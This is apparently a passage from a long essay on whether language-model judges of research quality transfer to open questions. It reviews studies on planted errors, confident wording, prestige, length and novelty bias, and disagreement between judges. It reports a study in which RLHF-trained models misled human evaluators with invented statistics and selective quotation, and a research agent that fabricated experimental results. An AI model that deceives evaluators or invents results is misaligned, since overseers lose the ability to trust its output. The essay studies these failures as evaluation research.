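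Two features of the design weaken this result. A missing detail isn't a fatal error, and a careful human reviewer might forgive it in an otherwise good paper. The researchers also defined "no change" generously. Their equivalence test supports that conclusion only if the data rule out any change larger than a margin chosen beforehand, and the margin for the overall rating was one point in either direction. By that standard, the judge in the invented table would have counted as unaffected by both the wording and the error.

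GPT-4o behaved more strangely as a meta-reviewer, when it read the paper, the human reviews and the authors' reply before giving an overall score. All three kinds of damage to the paper raised that score, by 0.32 to 0.36 points with a plain prompt and by almost half a point with ICLR's review template. The kinds of damage were very different but had nearly the same effect, so the cause is probably something they shared, such as GPT-4o having rewritten the text. Changing only the human reviewers' recommendation, to a strong reject, lowered the score by 1.65 points with the plain prompt. A firmly stated verdict from someone else therefore changed the score much more than any damage to the paper did, although asking GPT-4o to score each quality separately first almost removed the effect.

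Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted errors that are harder to excuse. They treat an empirical paper as a chain in which the results support the conclusions and the conclusions support the main finding. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to map this chain in 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing, break one link, and edit the text to match. The edit might restate a correlation as a cause, claim an improvement that the experiments never showed, or weaken a result so that the conclusion no longer followed, for example by changing a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807.

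These edits produced 391 flawed versions. Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 harmless ones, with British spelling in place of American, a few typos, or tables moved to the end. An automatic reviewer writes a somewhat different review after any change to the text, so the harmless versions serve as a baseline for testing whether a broken argument changes the review more than a harmless edit does.

For all twelve automatic reviewers, it did not, at least to a statistically significant degree. Dycke and Gurevych looked at the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive remarks, and the overall score. They summarised the three in one measure:

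z = |mean change after errors − mean change after harmless edits| / standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits

The best reviewer reached 0.126, so its average response to a planted error was about an eighth of the standard deviation of its ordinary fluctuations. A simulated reviewer, included to check that the method could detect a competent one, always mentioned the planted error and lowered its score. It reached 1.702.

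Part of the problem was that the reviews varied so much. Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of an original paper with reviews of a harmlessly edited version. Of all the points made in either, between 27 and 57 percent appeared in both, depending on the reviewer. That much variation could hide a small response to errors, so the finding doesn't rule one out. Three researchers who checked a sample of the edits meant to introduce errors judged that 90 percent did damage the paper's soundness, though they often disagreed about which ones.

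Dycke and Gurevych also suggest why earlier studies had found model reviewers better at spotting errors. A model can catch some of those errors, such as a mistake in a well-known formula, by remembering the correct version. But it has to reason to notice that a conclusion goes beyond a particular paper's results, and a judge of open questions has no answer to remember.

There is less evidence on the effect of wording alone. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) added exaggerated praise of one paper's contribution to its abstract and conclusion, without giving any data. A reviewing system built on GPT-4o scored each version five times on a 100-point scale. The mean score rose from 85.8 to 88.4, and the researchers conclude that exaggerated language influenced the model.

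The scores support that conclusion only weakly. The original version received 85, 85, 87, 87 and 85, and the exaggerated one 85, 92, 92, 85 and 88. Two of the five exaggerated runs scored 85, the original's most common score, and the difference between the versions could easily be chance. Li, Li and colleagues exaggerated the novelty of 508 papers and found no gain. But exaggerating novelty also makes a paper claim more than it delivered, which a good reviewer should mark down, so an increase from the bolder tone and a penalty for the overclaim could have cancelled out. A cleaner test of wording would change "the results suggest" to "the results show" only where the evidence justifies either phrase.

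### Finding errors in real papers

Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes researchers actually make, so *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests models on real ones. Its benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 papers with 91 errors that were serious enough to cause a correction or retraction and that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. A model reads the whole paper, including figures, and lists every error it finds.

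In 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 percent of the known errors. Its precision, the share of its reports that matched a known error, was 6.1 percent, so it made about fifteen false reports for every true one. Son and colleagues counted any reported error outside their list as false, though they judged that models rarely found real errors outside it. Models also seldom found the same error again when they reread the paper. With four attempts, o3 found 37.8 percent of the errors at least once.

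Scores on mathematical errors have since risen sharply. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model found 16 errors (55.2 percent). The tool, which splits a paper into parts and spends more computing power on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7 percent). In one paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that refuted the main theorem.

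Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with a figure of 21.1 percent for the best model in 2025, but the two aren't directly comparable. The 21.1 percent matches o3's result on the whole benchmark, which includes many duplicated images. o3 did much better at mathematics, finding 62.6 percent of equation and proof errors within four attempts. The Google researchers also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, and one of them checked its decisions. Because the corrections and retractions were public, a newer model's training data may have included descriptions of some of the errors.

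False reports remain a problem. When Google offered the tool to authors before two conference deadlines, more than 90 percent of survey respondents found it mostly or very helpful. But only 55.8 percent at one conference and 64.8 percent at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact.

The higher scores weaken any claim that models can't follow technical reasoning. The reviewers in Dycke and Gurevych's study date from 2023 to 2025, and current models might respond to the same planted errors. But the Paper Assistant Tool finds errors without rating or ranking papers, while a judge has to find the fault and then lower its score by enough. Model reviewers have accepted fabricated papers even while raising concerns about them. A team testing a model as a judge should therefore check how far the score falls as well as whether the review mentions the error.

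SPOT also leaves out the errors that matter most on open questions. Son and colleagues excluded any error that a paper's own authors hadn't conceded, because much of the work was in unsettled areas of research. That rule makes the answer key reliable, but it also means a flaw like the one in the honesty test, which counts ignorance as dishonesty, would enter the benchmark only after the field had agreed it was a flaw.

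### People as judges

A team that distrusts a model's judgement might ask people instead, but persuasive writing affects them too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) appeared to show that ordinary training could make this worse. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people approve of, or that a second model predicts they would approve of. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes to judge each program.

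Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made people believe them more. Evaluators accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers about the stories before training and 65.1 percent afterwards. With a different reward model, the figure rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotation and internally consistent arguments, whereas the untrained models had sometimes contradicted themselves.

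Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious faults in the training. The reward model was never given the story, so it couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 87 percent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they fixed these faults in one of the story experiments and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent instead of leaving it flat. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

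Their critique removes most of the experiment's value as evidence about normal RLHF, but the faults make it more interesting for research-quality judges. A reward model that is given a question and an argument, but not the story that would settle the answer, can reward only what sounds right, much like a judge of an open question. The measurements of human judges also hold, however the arguments were produced. People who had the relevant text and were paid more for correct decisions still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers when the argument was good and time was short.

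A judge without access to the facts doesn't always reward the wrong thing, however. Chandna and colleagues also ran their improved set-up with the original faults restored, so the reward model again received no story and the model in training received only the beginning. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. How a writer learns to exploit such a judge is a separate question from how the judge evaluates a single text.

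A larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British political issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after talking, and the AI systems shifted their views 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

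Persuasion increased with the number of factual claims. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had been coached with the help of the AI. Confident phrasing doesn't explain the AI systems' advantage. They used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, though also fewer hedges, and the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for both.

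Across thirteen groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Participants hardly noticed when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". The researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random and had only thirteen averages to compare, so something else that goes along with making more claims could explain part of the effect.

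Nobody in these conversations was judging research, and an expert reading a proposal knows more than the participants did and has a duty to check its claims. The AI systems' effect had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 by a follow-up five to ten months later. But the immediate effect is what matters for a referee who scores a paper right after reading it.

If the same thing happens with research, a wording test that only replaces "may" with "does" will miss much of the problem. A proposal could sound modest and still overwhelm the judge with figures, citations and secondary findings. A team could test for this by adding true but irrelevant claims to a proposal. Because this also makes the text longer, the test would need a comparison version with equally long padding that contains no claims.

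### When confidence is real evidence

Someone might object that a judge should consider confidence. In the invented set of 100 studies, 40 of the 50 confident ones were correct, so a reader who ignored tone would lose useful information. Authors often know about weaknesses that their papers don't describe, and their hesitant tone may be the only sign of them.

In ordinary papers, as the objection says, a confident tone can reflect what the authors know, which is why the test holds the evidence fixed. When an experimenter rewrites a proposal more boldly, the new tone comes from the experimenter's instructions and isn't evidence of what the authors know. The two versions deserve the same score, just as a mathematician who has checked every line of a proof learns nothing more from the word "clearly". The judge can't know that somebody changed the tone, so a higher score for the bolder version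 isn't necessarily foolish, but the difference between the scores measures how much the judge relies on tone when it can read the reasoning.

This also suggests using the wording test as a warning sign. A team can measure how much bold wording changes scores on checkable questions and on open ones, since neither measurement requires knowing the answers. If bold wording adds 0.1 points to the score of a finished experiment and 0.6 to the score of an open proposal, the judge is relying more on tone where nobody can check its verdict.

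Planted errors also work on open questions, because some reasoning is flawed whatever the answer turns out to be. Suppose the proposal for the honesty test includes a step that checks whether the model knows each fact before counting a false answer as dishonest. The team replaces that step with an equally confident sentence about shuffling the order of the questions, but keeps the claim that the test separates dishonesty from ignorance. A reader can see that the second version no longer supports this claim without knowing how to measure honesty. If the judge still scores the proposal 8, it has missed a gap in the argument.

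A fall in the score would be less informative, because the team can plant only errors it already recognises. For example, the original proposal might establish what the model knows by asking it directly, and a model that also hides its knowledge when asked would appear ignorant. If neither the team nor the judge has thought of this, nobody will plant the error, and the judge can respond correctly in both tests while still giving the flawed original an 8.

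## Bias toward length, prestige and familiar framings

Confident tone is one of many surface features that can mislead a judge. These are properties of a text or its author that can change without affecting the quality of the research, such as a proposal's length, the author's university, or a resemblance to earlier work. An experimenter can rewrite a proposal to make it sound bolder, but it is much harder to make an unfamiliar idea familiar without turning it into a different idea. Researchers can test for bias toward features like familiarity without rewriting the proposals.

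### The subset test

The subset test uses questions with known answers. To test for a preference for long proposals, for example, a researcher splits pairs of ideas into two subsets. In the supported subset, the longer idea is the correct answer, so a judge that always chose the longer idea would get every pair right. The same judge would get every pair wrong in the unsupported subset, where the shorter idea is correct. A judge that ignores length should do about equally well on both subsets, so a large gap suggests that the judge relies on length.

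Wen and colleagues first tested their judge of AI research ideas for biases that they thought human experts might have. The judge's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer or the older idea had won. The judge slightly favoured longer ideas but could still recognise long ideas that failed. To test for a preference for famous laboratories, they used matched pairs and added names such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to the summaries of losing ideas, and the judge's accuracy held up.

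They then used a language model to find more features. The model read five pairs at a time and described how the judge's preferred ideas differed from its rejected ones. After 500 rounds, the model checked whether each description fitted the winning idea better than the losing one in each test pair. Wen and colleagues kept the 289 features that favoured the winner in 25 to 75 percent of pairs. They flagged a feature if accuracy on its unsupported subset fell below 62 percent, and cleared it otherwise. The table gives the judge's accuracy in percent.

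| Feature of the idea | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 289 features | 81.3 | 68.5 |
| Average of the 255 cleared features | 81.1 | 69.4 |
| Average of the 34 flagged features | 82.1 | 61.3 |
| Uses more advanced mathematics | 79.7 | 73.8 |
| Comes with a more detailed technical description | 77.9 | 70.6 |
| Proposes a new conceptual framework | 81.6 | 61.2 |
| Suits a specific domain or problem | 80.6 | 62.0 |
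| Tailors architecture and training to particular data | 83.2 | 64.6 |

Mathematical complexity often misled the human experts but lowered the judge's accuracy by only about six points. Complex and specialised ideas were a bigger problem for the judge, and both features were flagged. The cut-off for flagging is somewhat arbitrary because it doesn't account for accuracy on the supported subset. The last two features in the table have the same gap of 18.6 points, but one is right at the cut-off and the other is well above it.

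A gap doesn't prove that the judge is biased. Wen and colleagues point out that a complicated idea that fails is harder to recognise than one that succeeds. If complicated ideas usually win, the ones that lose may lose narrowly, in which case even a judge that ignored complexity would do worse on them. Close calls alone can produce a gap as large as the 12.8-point average between Wen and colleagues' subsets, since Mule and colleagues' judge did about 14 points worse on the closest pairs than on clear-cut ones. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing supported and unsupported pairs with equal score differences.

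Some biases come from what the judge reads, and developers can reduce these without retraining it. When Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, without further training, only the abstracts of related papers, it started to favour older ideas, and its accuracy on 600 test pairs fell from 42.0 to 38.8 percent. With summaries of the full papers, the bias shrank and accuracy rose to 53.0 percent.

### How accuracy can fall when the judge stays the same

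A judge's overall accuracy depends on the mix of questions. If s is the share of supported items, then

accuracy = s × (accuracy on supported items) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on unsupported items)

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows what share of open questions is supported. With Wen and colleagues' averages for all 289 features and 66 percent of items supported, accuracy is about 77 percent, which matches the judge's score on the full test. If only 30 percent of open questions are supported, accuracy falls to 72.3 percent. With the averages for the flagged features, it falls to 67.5 percent. The judge's ability on each kind of item does not change between these cases.

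The loss could be larger in practice, because these figures cover one feature at a time. The right answer to an open question might be the proposal that is shorter, less specialised and without a new framework. Wen and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy when several features point to the wrong proposal at once.

A team can't run the subset test on open questions, because sorting the items requires knowing which idea is better. It can still count how often the judge chooses the idea that has more of the feature. If every wrong answer counts as a choice of the other idea, this rate is

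s × (accuracy on supported items) + (1 − s) × (1 − accuracy on unsupported items)

With the flagged averages, the rate is 67 percent when 66 percent of items are supported, and 52 percent when 30 percent are. The team could tell from a drop of this size that its open questions differ from its test questions, even without answers to the open ones.

But the judge may also rely more on the feature when a question is unfamiliar. Suppose the better idea has more of the feature in 30 percent of the open questions, and the judge is right on 95 percent of these but only 45 percent of the rest. Its accuracy falls from 75 percent on the test questions to 60 percent, but it still chooses the idea with more of the feature 67 percent of the time, the same rate as before.

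### Famous authors and institutions

Bias toward prestige is easier to test, because an experimenter can change the name on a paper without changing the text. Huber, Inoua and colleagues did this in *Nobel and novice* (2022), using an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, his little-known former student. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23 percent recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 65 percent of those who saw only Inoua's.

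The name also affected who agreed to review. According to an account of the experiment in *Pandora's Box*, 38.5 percent of researchers accepted when the invitation named Smith, compared with 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. To account for this, the experimenters randomly assigned one of the three versions to reviewers who had accepted without seeing a name. The result comes from a single paper and an unusually famous author.

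Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied submissions to a computer science conference. Four people reviewed each paper, and two of them could see the authors' names and affiliations. Seeing them multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company. The last figure would raise an even chance of a positive review to 68 percent. The two groups of reviewers weren't perfectly comparable, because reviewers bid for papers, and those who could see names may have picked authors whose work they already liked.

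Tomkins and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which Peters and Ceci took twelve published papers and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names from invented institutions. Only nine were fully reviewed, because editors or reviewers recognised the others, and eight of the nine were rejected, often for serious flaws in their methods. Prestige may not explain all eight rejections. Nobody resubmitted the papers under their original names for comparison, and reviewers often disagree about the same paper.

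*Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments on prestige bias are rare, usually cover one journal or conference, and sometimes contradict one another. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports little sign of this bias in reviews of abstracts.

Model reviewers also respond to prestige, at least a little. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less prestigious public universities in the same states. As a reviewer, the model recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when it could see an author than when it couldn't, a difference equal to about a quarter of the average rejection rate of 6.7 percent.

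Prestige accounts for only part of this 1.7-percentage-point difference. The model recommended rejecting papers from the less prestigious universities 0.5 points more often than papers from Harvard and Stanford, so they still did better than papers with no author. The 1.7-point figure is also less certain than one might assume from the audit's 402,500 responses. Only 500 of the reviewer recommendations were for papers without an author, and 1.7 percent of 500 is eight or nine recommendations.

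The evidence on quality scores is stronger, but the effect is tiny. Acting as an editor, GPT-4o-mini scored papers from the less prestigious universities about 1 percent lower, which is less than one point on a score of 80 out of 100. The penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for weaker papers, because the ten they tested had all been accepted by a selective journal and were too far from the cutoff for a small change in score to decide the outcome.

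Hiding authors' names may not remove the effect. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers from the text alone, because earlier versions or news coverage had entered its training data. Howell and colleagues had to alter titles and abstracts before it stopped recognising the papers. They also describe an audit of nine models in which some biases barely showed in the final scores but appeared in the probabilities the models assigned to each possible score, so a team that checks only the final scores could miss them.

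Results for one model may not apply to another, because models can differ even in the direction of their preferences. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had models decide which of two researchers should get access to papers, data or a CV. Three large commercial models favoured researchers from the Global South, and two small open ones favoured those from the Global North. The models were not judging research in this task.

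The citation-trained Scientific Judge isn't given author names, but its training labels may still reflect them, and a title and abstract can reveal a well-known group. Tong and colleagues therefore tested it on 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer science professor, in the same quarter and subfield, and on 245 pairs with closely matched topics. On both sets, training improved the accuracy of the two Qwen3 judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so prestige and topic can't explain everything they learned.

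This test mostly removes prestige as a clue, though the professor's co-authors could differ. It doesn't show how often the judge picks a weaker paper because it comes from a famous group. To measure that, Tong and colleagues would need pairs in which the famous group's paper had fewer citations.

### Novel work and the labels that undervalue it

A judge can also learn to prefer familiar work because its training labels are biased toward it. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) scored the novelty of about a million articles from 2001. An article counted as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and a new combination added more to the score if the journals had little in common. Only 11 percent of the articles made any new combination. The researchers called an article highly novel if its score was in the top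 1 percent of its field.

Over 14 years, highly novel articles had 40 percent higher odds than comparable articles of being among the most cited 1 percent in their field. But in the first three years they were less likely to be in that group. Moderately novel articles took even longer, at least nine years, to gain a clear advantage. Highly novel articles also appeared in journals with 18 percent lower impact factors, which measure how often researchers cite a journal's recent articles.

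These delays matter for judges that learn from citations or journal tiers. Tong and colleagues tested theirs on papers from 2025 using citation counts from 22 July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old. If the pattern from 2001 still holds, a highly novel paper will often lose such a comparison even if it later has more influence, and a judge that correctly predicted that influence would be marked wrong. A judge trained on journal tiers has a similar problem, which waiting longer doesn't fix because the journal that published a paper never changes.

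The evidence on novelty is mixed. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, reports that reviewers' recommendations weren't strongly associated with novelty, and that more novel papers received more citations after only one year. The samples differ, so both results may be right, and a developer would have to check whether its own labels penalise novelty.

### Machine-written papers

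A paper's style can also be familiar to a judge. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared how model reviewers treated papers by people and papers by models. They took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had a research agent, built on DeepSeek models, write papers on the same topics. A review agent built on DeepSeek-R1 then simulated peer review, with three reviewers, author replies and a final summary. It accepted papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10.

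The review agent accepted 78 percent of the machine-written papers and 49 percent of the human-written ones. Their average scores were 6.21 and 5.94, so the acceptance threshold turned a difference of about a quarter of a point into one of 29 percentage points.

Li and colleagues had already checked the review agent on 100 other ICLR submissions, half accepted and half rejected. Its decisions matched the conference's 73.7 percent of the time. But people wrote all of those papers, so the check did not show how the agent would treat machine-written ones. A developer who tests a judge only on older, human-written research could make the same mistake.

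The machine-written papers might have deserved their higher scores, so Li and colleagues asked people to compare them with the human-written ones. They chose the 15 pairs in which the machine-written paper had outscored the human-written one by the most, about 0.8 points on average. Thirteen annotators, including three of the study's authors, judged the pairs without knowing who had written the papers, with two annotators per pair. The annotators preferred the human-written paper in 56.7 percent of judgements and the machine-written one in 33.3 percent.

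Those percentages are 17 judgements against 10, with 3 ties, which is too few to show that people generally preferred the human papers. Choosing the most extreme pairs also exaggerates the disagreement, since the review agent was most likely to be wrong on those pairs. But the annotators saw the human papers without their figures and appendices, which probably put those papers at a disadvantage. The comparison shows that people didn't share the agent's clear preference on these pairs, but it doesn't cover the other 85.

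The machine-written papers are also doubtful because the research agent, to save time, predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. A reviewer can't always tell this from the text, but invented results don't establish a paper's conclusions, however plausible those conclusions look.

To test style directly, Li and colleagues had a model rephrase parts of the human-written papers while keeping the content the same. With 40 percent of the text rephrased, one group's average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That gain is nearly as large as the original difference between human-written and machine-written papers, though this group had started with lower scores.

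Across all 200 papers, shorter ones scored slightly higher, whereas Wen and colleagues found a slight preference for longer ideas. But the correlation could arise simply because the machine-written papers were both shorter and higher-scoring. To show that the review agent prefers short papers, Li and colleagues would need to find the same pattern within each group, or find that shortening papers without changing anything else raises their scores.

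They also found that human-written papers tended to score lower the more negative words, such as "risk", "bias" or "failure", their abstracts contained. Some papers on these subjects remained below the threshold after five rounds of revision, although the conference's reviewers had given them middling scores and accepted one of them. The pattern is relevant to AI safety research, but it is only a correlation, and the papers may have had other weaknesses. A judge with this bias would still be a poor choice for the honesty test, because a good proposal for such a test has to describe how models deceive people and how the test could fail.

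### Why familiarity matters most for open questions

There is a specific reason to expect familiarity to become a less reliable clue when a question is open, while length and prestige may or may not. Checkable questions are the ones that somebody has answered, often with existing methods, so a judge trained on them sees many cases in which the familiar approach worked. Some questions are still open because familiar approaches have failed, so the right answer to those is more likely to come from an approach that is rare in the training data. In the subset test, the share of supported items falls.

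Suppose the team working on honesty receives two proposals. One would ask a model thousands of factual questions and count the false answers, as most earlier tests did. The other would first find out what the model knows, then look for situations where it has something to gain by saying otherwise. The judge has seen hundreds of tests like the first produce clear results, and hardly any like the second, so it may prefer the first even though that test would count ignorance as dishonesty.

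Not every open question needs a new approach. Some are open only because the experiment is expensive or nobody has got round to it, and the familiar method may well be the best one for those. How much a team should worry about this bias depends on why the question is still open.

The team can test for part of the bias without knowing the answer. They could write two versions of the second proposal with the same procedure, one in the vocabulary of standard machine-learning benchmarks and one in the vocabulary of psychological testing. If the benchmark version gets a higher score, the judge is responding to familiar wording. But the procedure is equally unusual in both versions, so this test can't detect a bias against unfamiliar ideas.

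### When a feature counts as evidence

Like confident tone, other surface features can be real evidence. Howell and colleagues acknowledge that an author's affiliation can carry information about resources and track record. The following formula gives the odds once the judge takes both the content and the feature into account:

odds that the work is sound = odds given the content × P(feature | sound work, content) / P(feature | unsound work, content)

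The final ratio compares how often the feature appears in sound and unsound work with the same content. If the ratio is 1, the feature adds nothing and the judge should ignore it. Reviewers at the WSDM conference who saw that a paper came from a top university gave it 1.58 times the odds of a positive review. This would be justified as a judgement of soundness only if, among papers that looked equally good, those from top universities had 1.58 times the odds of being sound.

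How much weight a judge should give to prestige depends on what it is predicting. A well-equipped laboratory is relevant to whether a team will finish an expensive experiment. It is much less relevant to whether an argument in the team's proposal is valid, because the judge can read the whole argument. A judge that gives one overall score may apply what it learned about the first question to the second.

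Developers can estimate the ratio on checkable questions, but only if their labels don't already contain the bias. If reviewers favour famous universities, papers from those universities will appear in better journals, and a developer who uses journal tiers as labels will conclude that affiliation predicts quality. Experimental results are safer labels.

A surface feature can also become a weaker sign of quality over time. Polished writing used to take effort and skill, so it may have been evidence of the care behind a paper. It is much weaker evidence now that a language model can polish any draft in minutes. A judge trained on older papers would still give polish as much weight as before.

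### Features nobody thinks to test

A judge can pass every available test and still rely on a feature that nobody has thought of. Wen and colleagues tested nearly 300 features but say they can't rule out such a case. Their language model could propose only differences that it could detect in five pairs and put into words. It might also share some of the judge's blind spots, since both learned from large amounts of similar text.

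The selection rule also excluded an important group of features, those that favoured the winner in more than 75 percent of pairs. A judge is especially likely to learn a shortcut that points to the right answer nine times in ten. Relying on it would do little harm on checkable questions, but a lot of harm on open ones if the shortcut stopped working there. A team could include such features in its own tests, because even a feature that is right nine times in ten would fail to favour the winner in about 158 of the 1,585 test pairs, enough to detect a large drop in accuracy.

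Bias is harder to detect when a feature such as length or prestige points to the right answer in every checkable pair. No pairs are then left for testing the judge without the feature's help, and a judge that relies only on the feature scores the same as one that understands the research. The two would give different answers only on questions where the feature no longer points to the right answer, and if those questions are all open, nobody can check which judge is right.

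## Growing disagreement among independently trained judges

Two judges can give the same answer to every checkable question and still differ on an open one. Their disagreement is visible even though nobody can check whether either answer is right. A team could therefore train several judges separately, show them the same open questions, and measure how often they disagree. If they disagree much more than they did on checkable questions, their accuracy may not have transferred to open ones.

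Independently trained judges disagree because training data usually fit more than one rule, a problem machine-learning researchers call underspecification. Suppose that in a team's training experiments, the honesty tests with the most questions were also the ones that separated dishonesty from ignorance. A judge could score perfectly by favouring either long tests or tests that make this distinction, and accidents of training, such as the order of the examples, may decide which rule it learns. Two judges that learned different rules would then disagree about a short test that separates dishonesty from ignorance well.

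When two judges pick different winners from the same pair of proposals, and one proposal really is better, one of the judges must be wrong. It follows that

disagreement rate ≤ error rate of judge 1 + error rate of judge 2

When two judges disagree on a pair, at least one of them is wrong, so judges that disagree on 30 percent of pairs are wrong on at least 15 percent on average. Their disagreement rate sets no upper limit on their errors, because two judges that always agree could both be wrong on every pair.

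### When disagreement matches the error rate

In some experiments, disagreement was a much better guide to error than this rule guarantees. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design on the same pictures, changing only the random starting values or the order of the pictures. They then measured how often the two networks disagreed on new pictures and how often each was wrong.

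The two networks' disagreement rate was nearly equal to their error rate, though it could have been anywhere from zero to twice as high. The error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate, or 0.9 to 1 times when the two networks had learned from different pictures. The rates were roughly equal even for networks that got half or more of the pictures wrong.

Jiang and colleagues proved that disagreement equals error on average under one condition. Imagine a large panel of judges in which 80 percent prefer proposal A and 20 percent prefer proposal B. Two judges picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent. Now suppose that when the panel splits this way, A really is better 80 percent of the time. A randomly chosen judge is wrong if it picks A when B is better, or B when A is better, which happens with probability

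0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 percent

The two rates are equal because the panel is calibrated, meaning the share of judges who choose an answer matches how often that answer is right. If A were better only half the time, the judges would still disagree 32 percent of the time but would be wrong 50 percent of the time.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the calibration condition can fail just when a team needs it, because a panel's calibration can get worse as its members disagree more. Nobody can check the panel's calibration on new data without the correct answers.

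### Disagreement on unfamiliar data

Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on one kind of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks first trained on a large general collection of images, disagreement still roughly matched error in nine of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

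Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a pattern that is useful even when disagreement and error aren't equal. They compared networks' accuracy on familiar images with their accuracy on images that differed in some way, such as fog or a new set of satellite pictures. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points lay close to a straight line for six of the eight changes they feature. Agreement between pairs of networks followed nearly the same line, and the agreement line can be drawn without correct labels for the new images.

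Suppose pairs of judges that agree on 90 percent of familiar questions agree on 80 percent of new ones, and pairs that agree on 80 percent of familiar questions agree on 65 percent of new ones. Each one-point drop in agreement on familiar questions then corresponds to a 1.5-point drop on new ones. If accuracy follows the same line, a judge with 85 percent accuracy on familiar questions should score about 72.5 percent on new ones. Baek and colleagues convert the percentages to a scale on which the points fit a line better before they fit the line. Where the pattern held, their estimates were off by 2 percentage points or less on average.

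The pattern failed for images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, where neither accuracy nor agreement formed a clear line, so a team could have seen from agreement alone that it shouldn't trust the prediction.

Research-quality judges are harder to test this way, because a line fitted to a few judges of similar accuracy is unreliable. Baek and colleagues had at least 50 networks for each comparison, while Gong and colleagues had only four management judges, trained on journal tiers, and all four were about equally accurate.

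Calibration matters for this method too. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, tested 19 image classifiers on artificially degraded pictures and found that the lines disappeared as calibration got worse. They also compared the probabilities behind the classifiers' choices. If one judge prefers proposal A with 99 percent confidence and another with 55 percent, a simple count of choices shows full agreement, even though the second judge is almost undecided.

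One of the probability measures gave the best estimate of error for 17 of the 22 kinds of degradation with a clear line. But when Schirmer and colleagues included the cases without a clear line, the simple count had the lowest median error in one of the two image collections. A team that doesn't know whether its judges' probabilities are reliable should probably report both.

### From image classifiers to judges of text

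Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran an early experiment with models closer to research-quality judges in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They pretrained a model five times on general text, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values and the sample of text. They then trained each version five times on the same human preferences, again with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models for each task and model size.

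On familiar data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. The largest ones picked the summary people preferred 71.4 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when choosing the best of 16 new summaries, two models from the same pretraining run agreed 56.7 percent of the time, while two from different runs agreed only 40.0 percent of the time. Random choices would have matched about 6 percent of the time.

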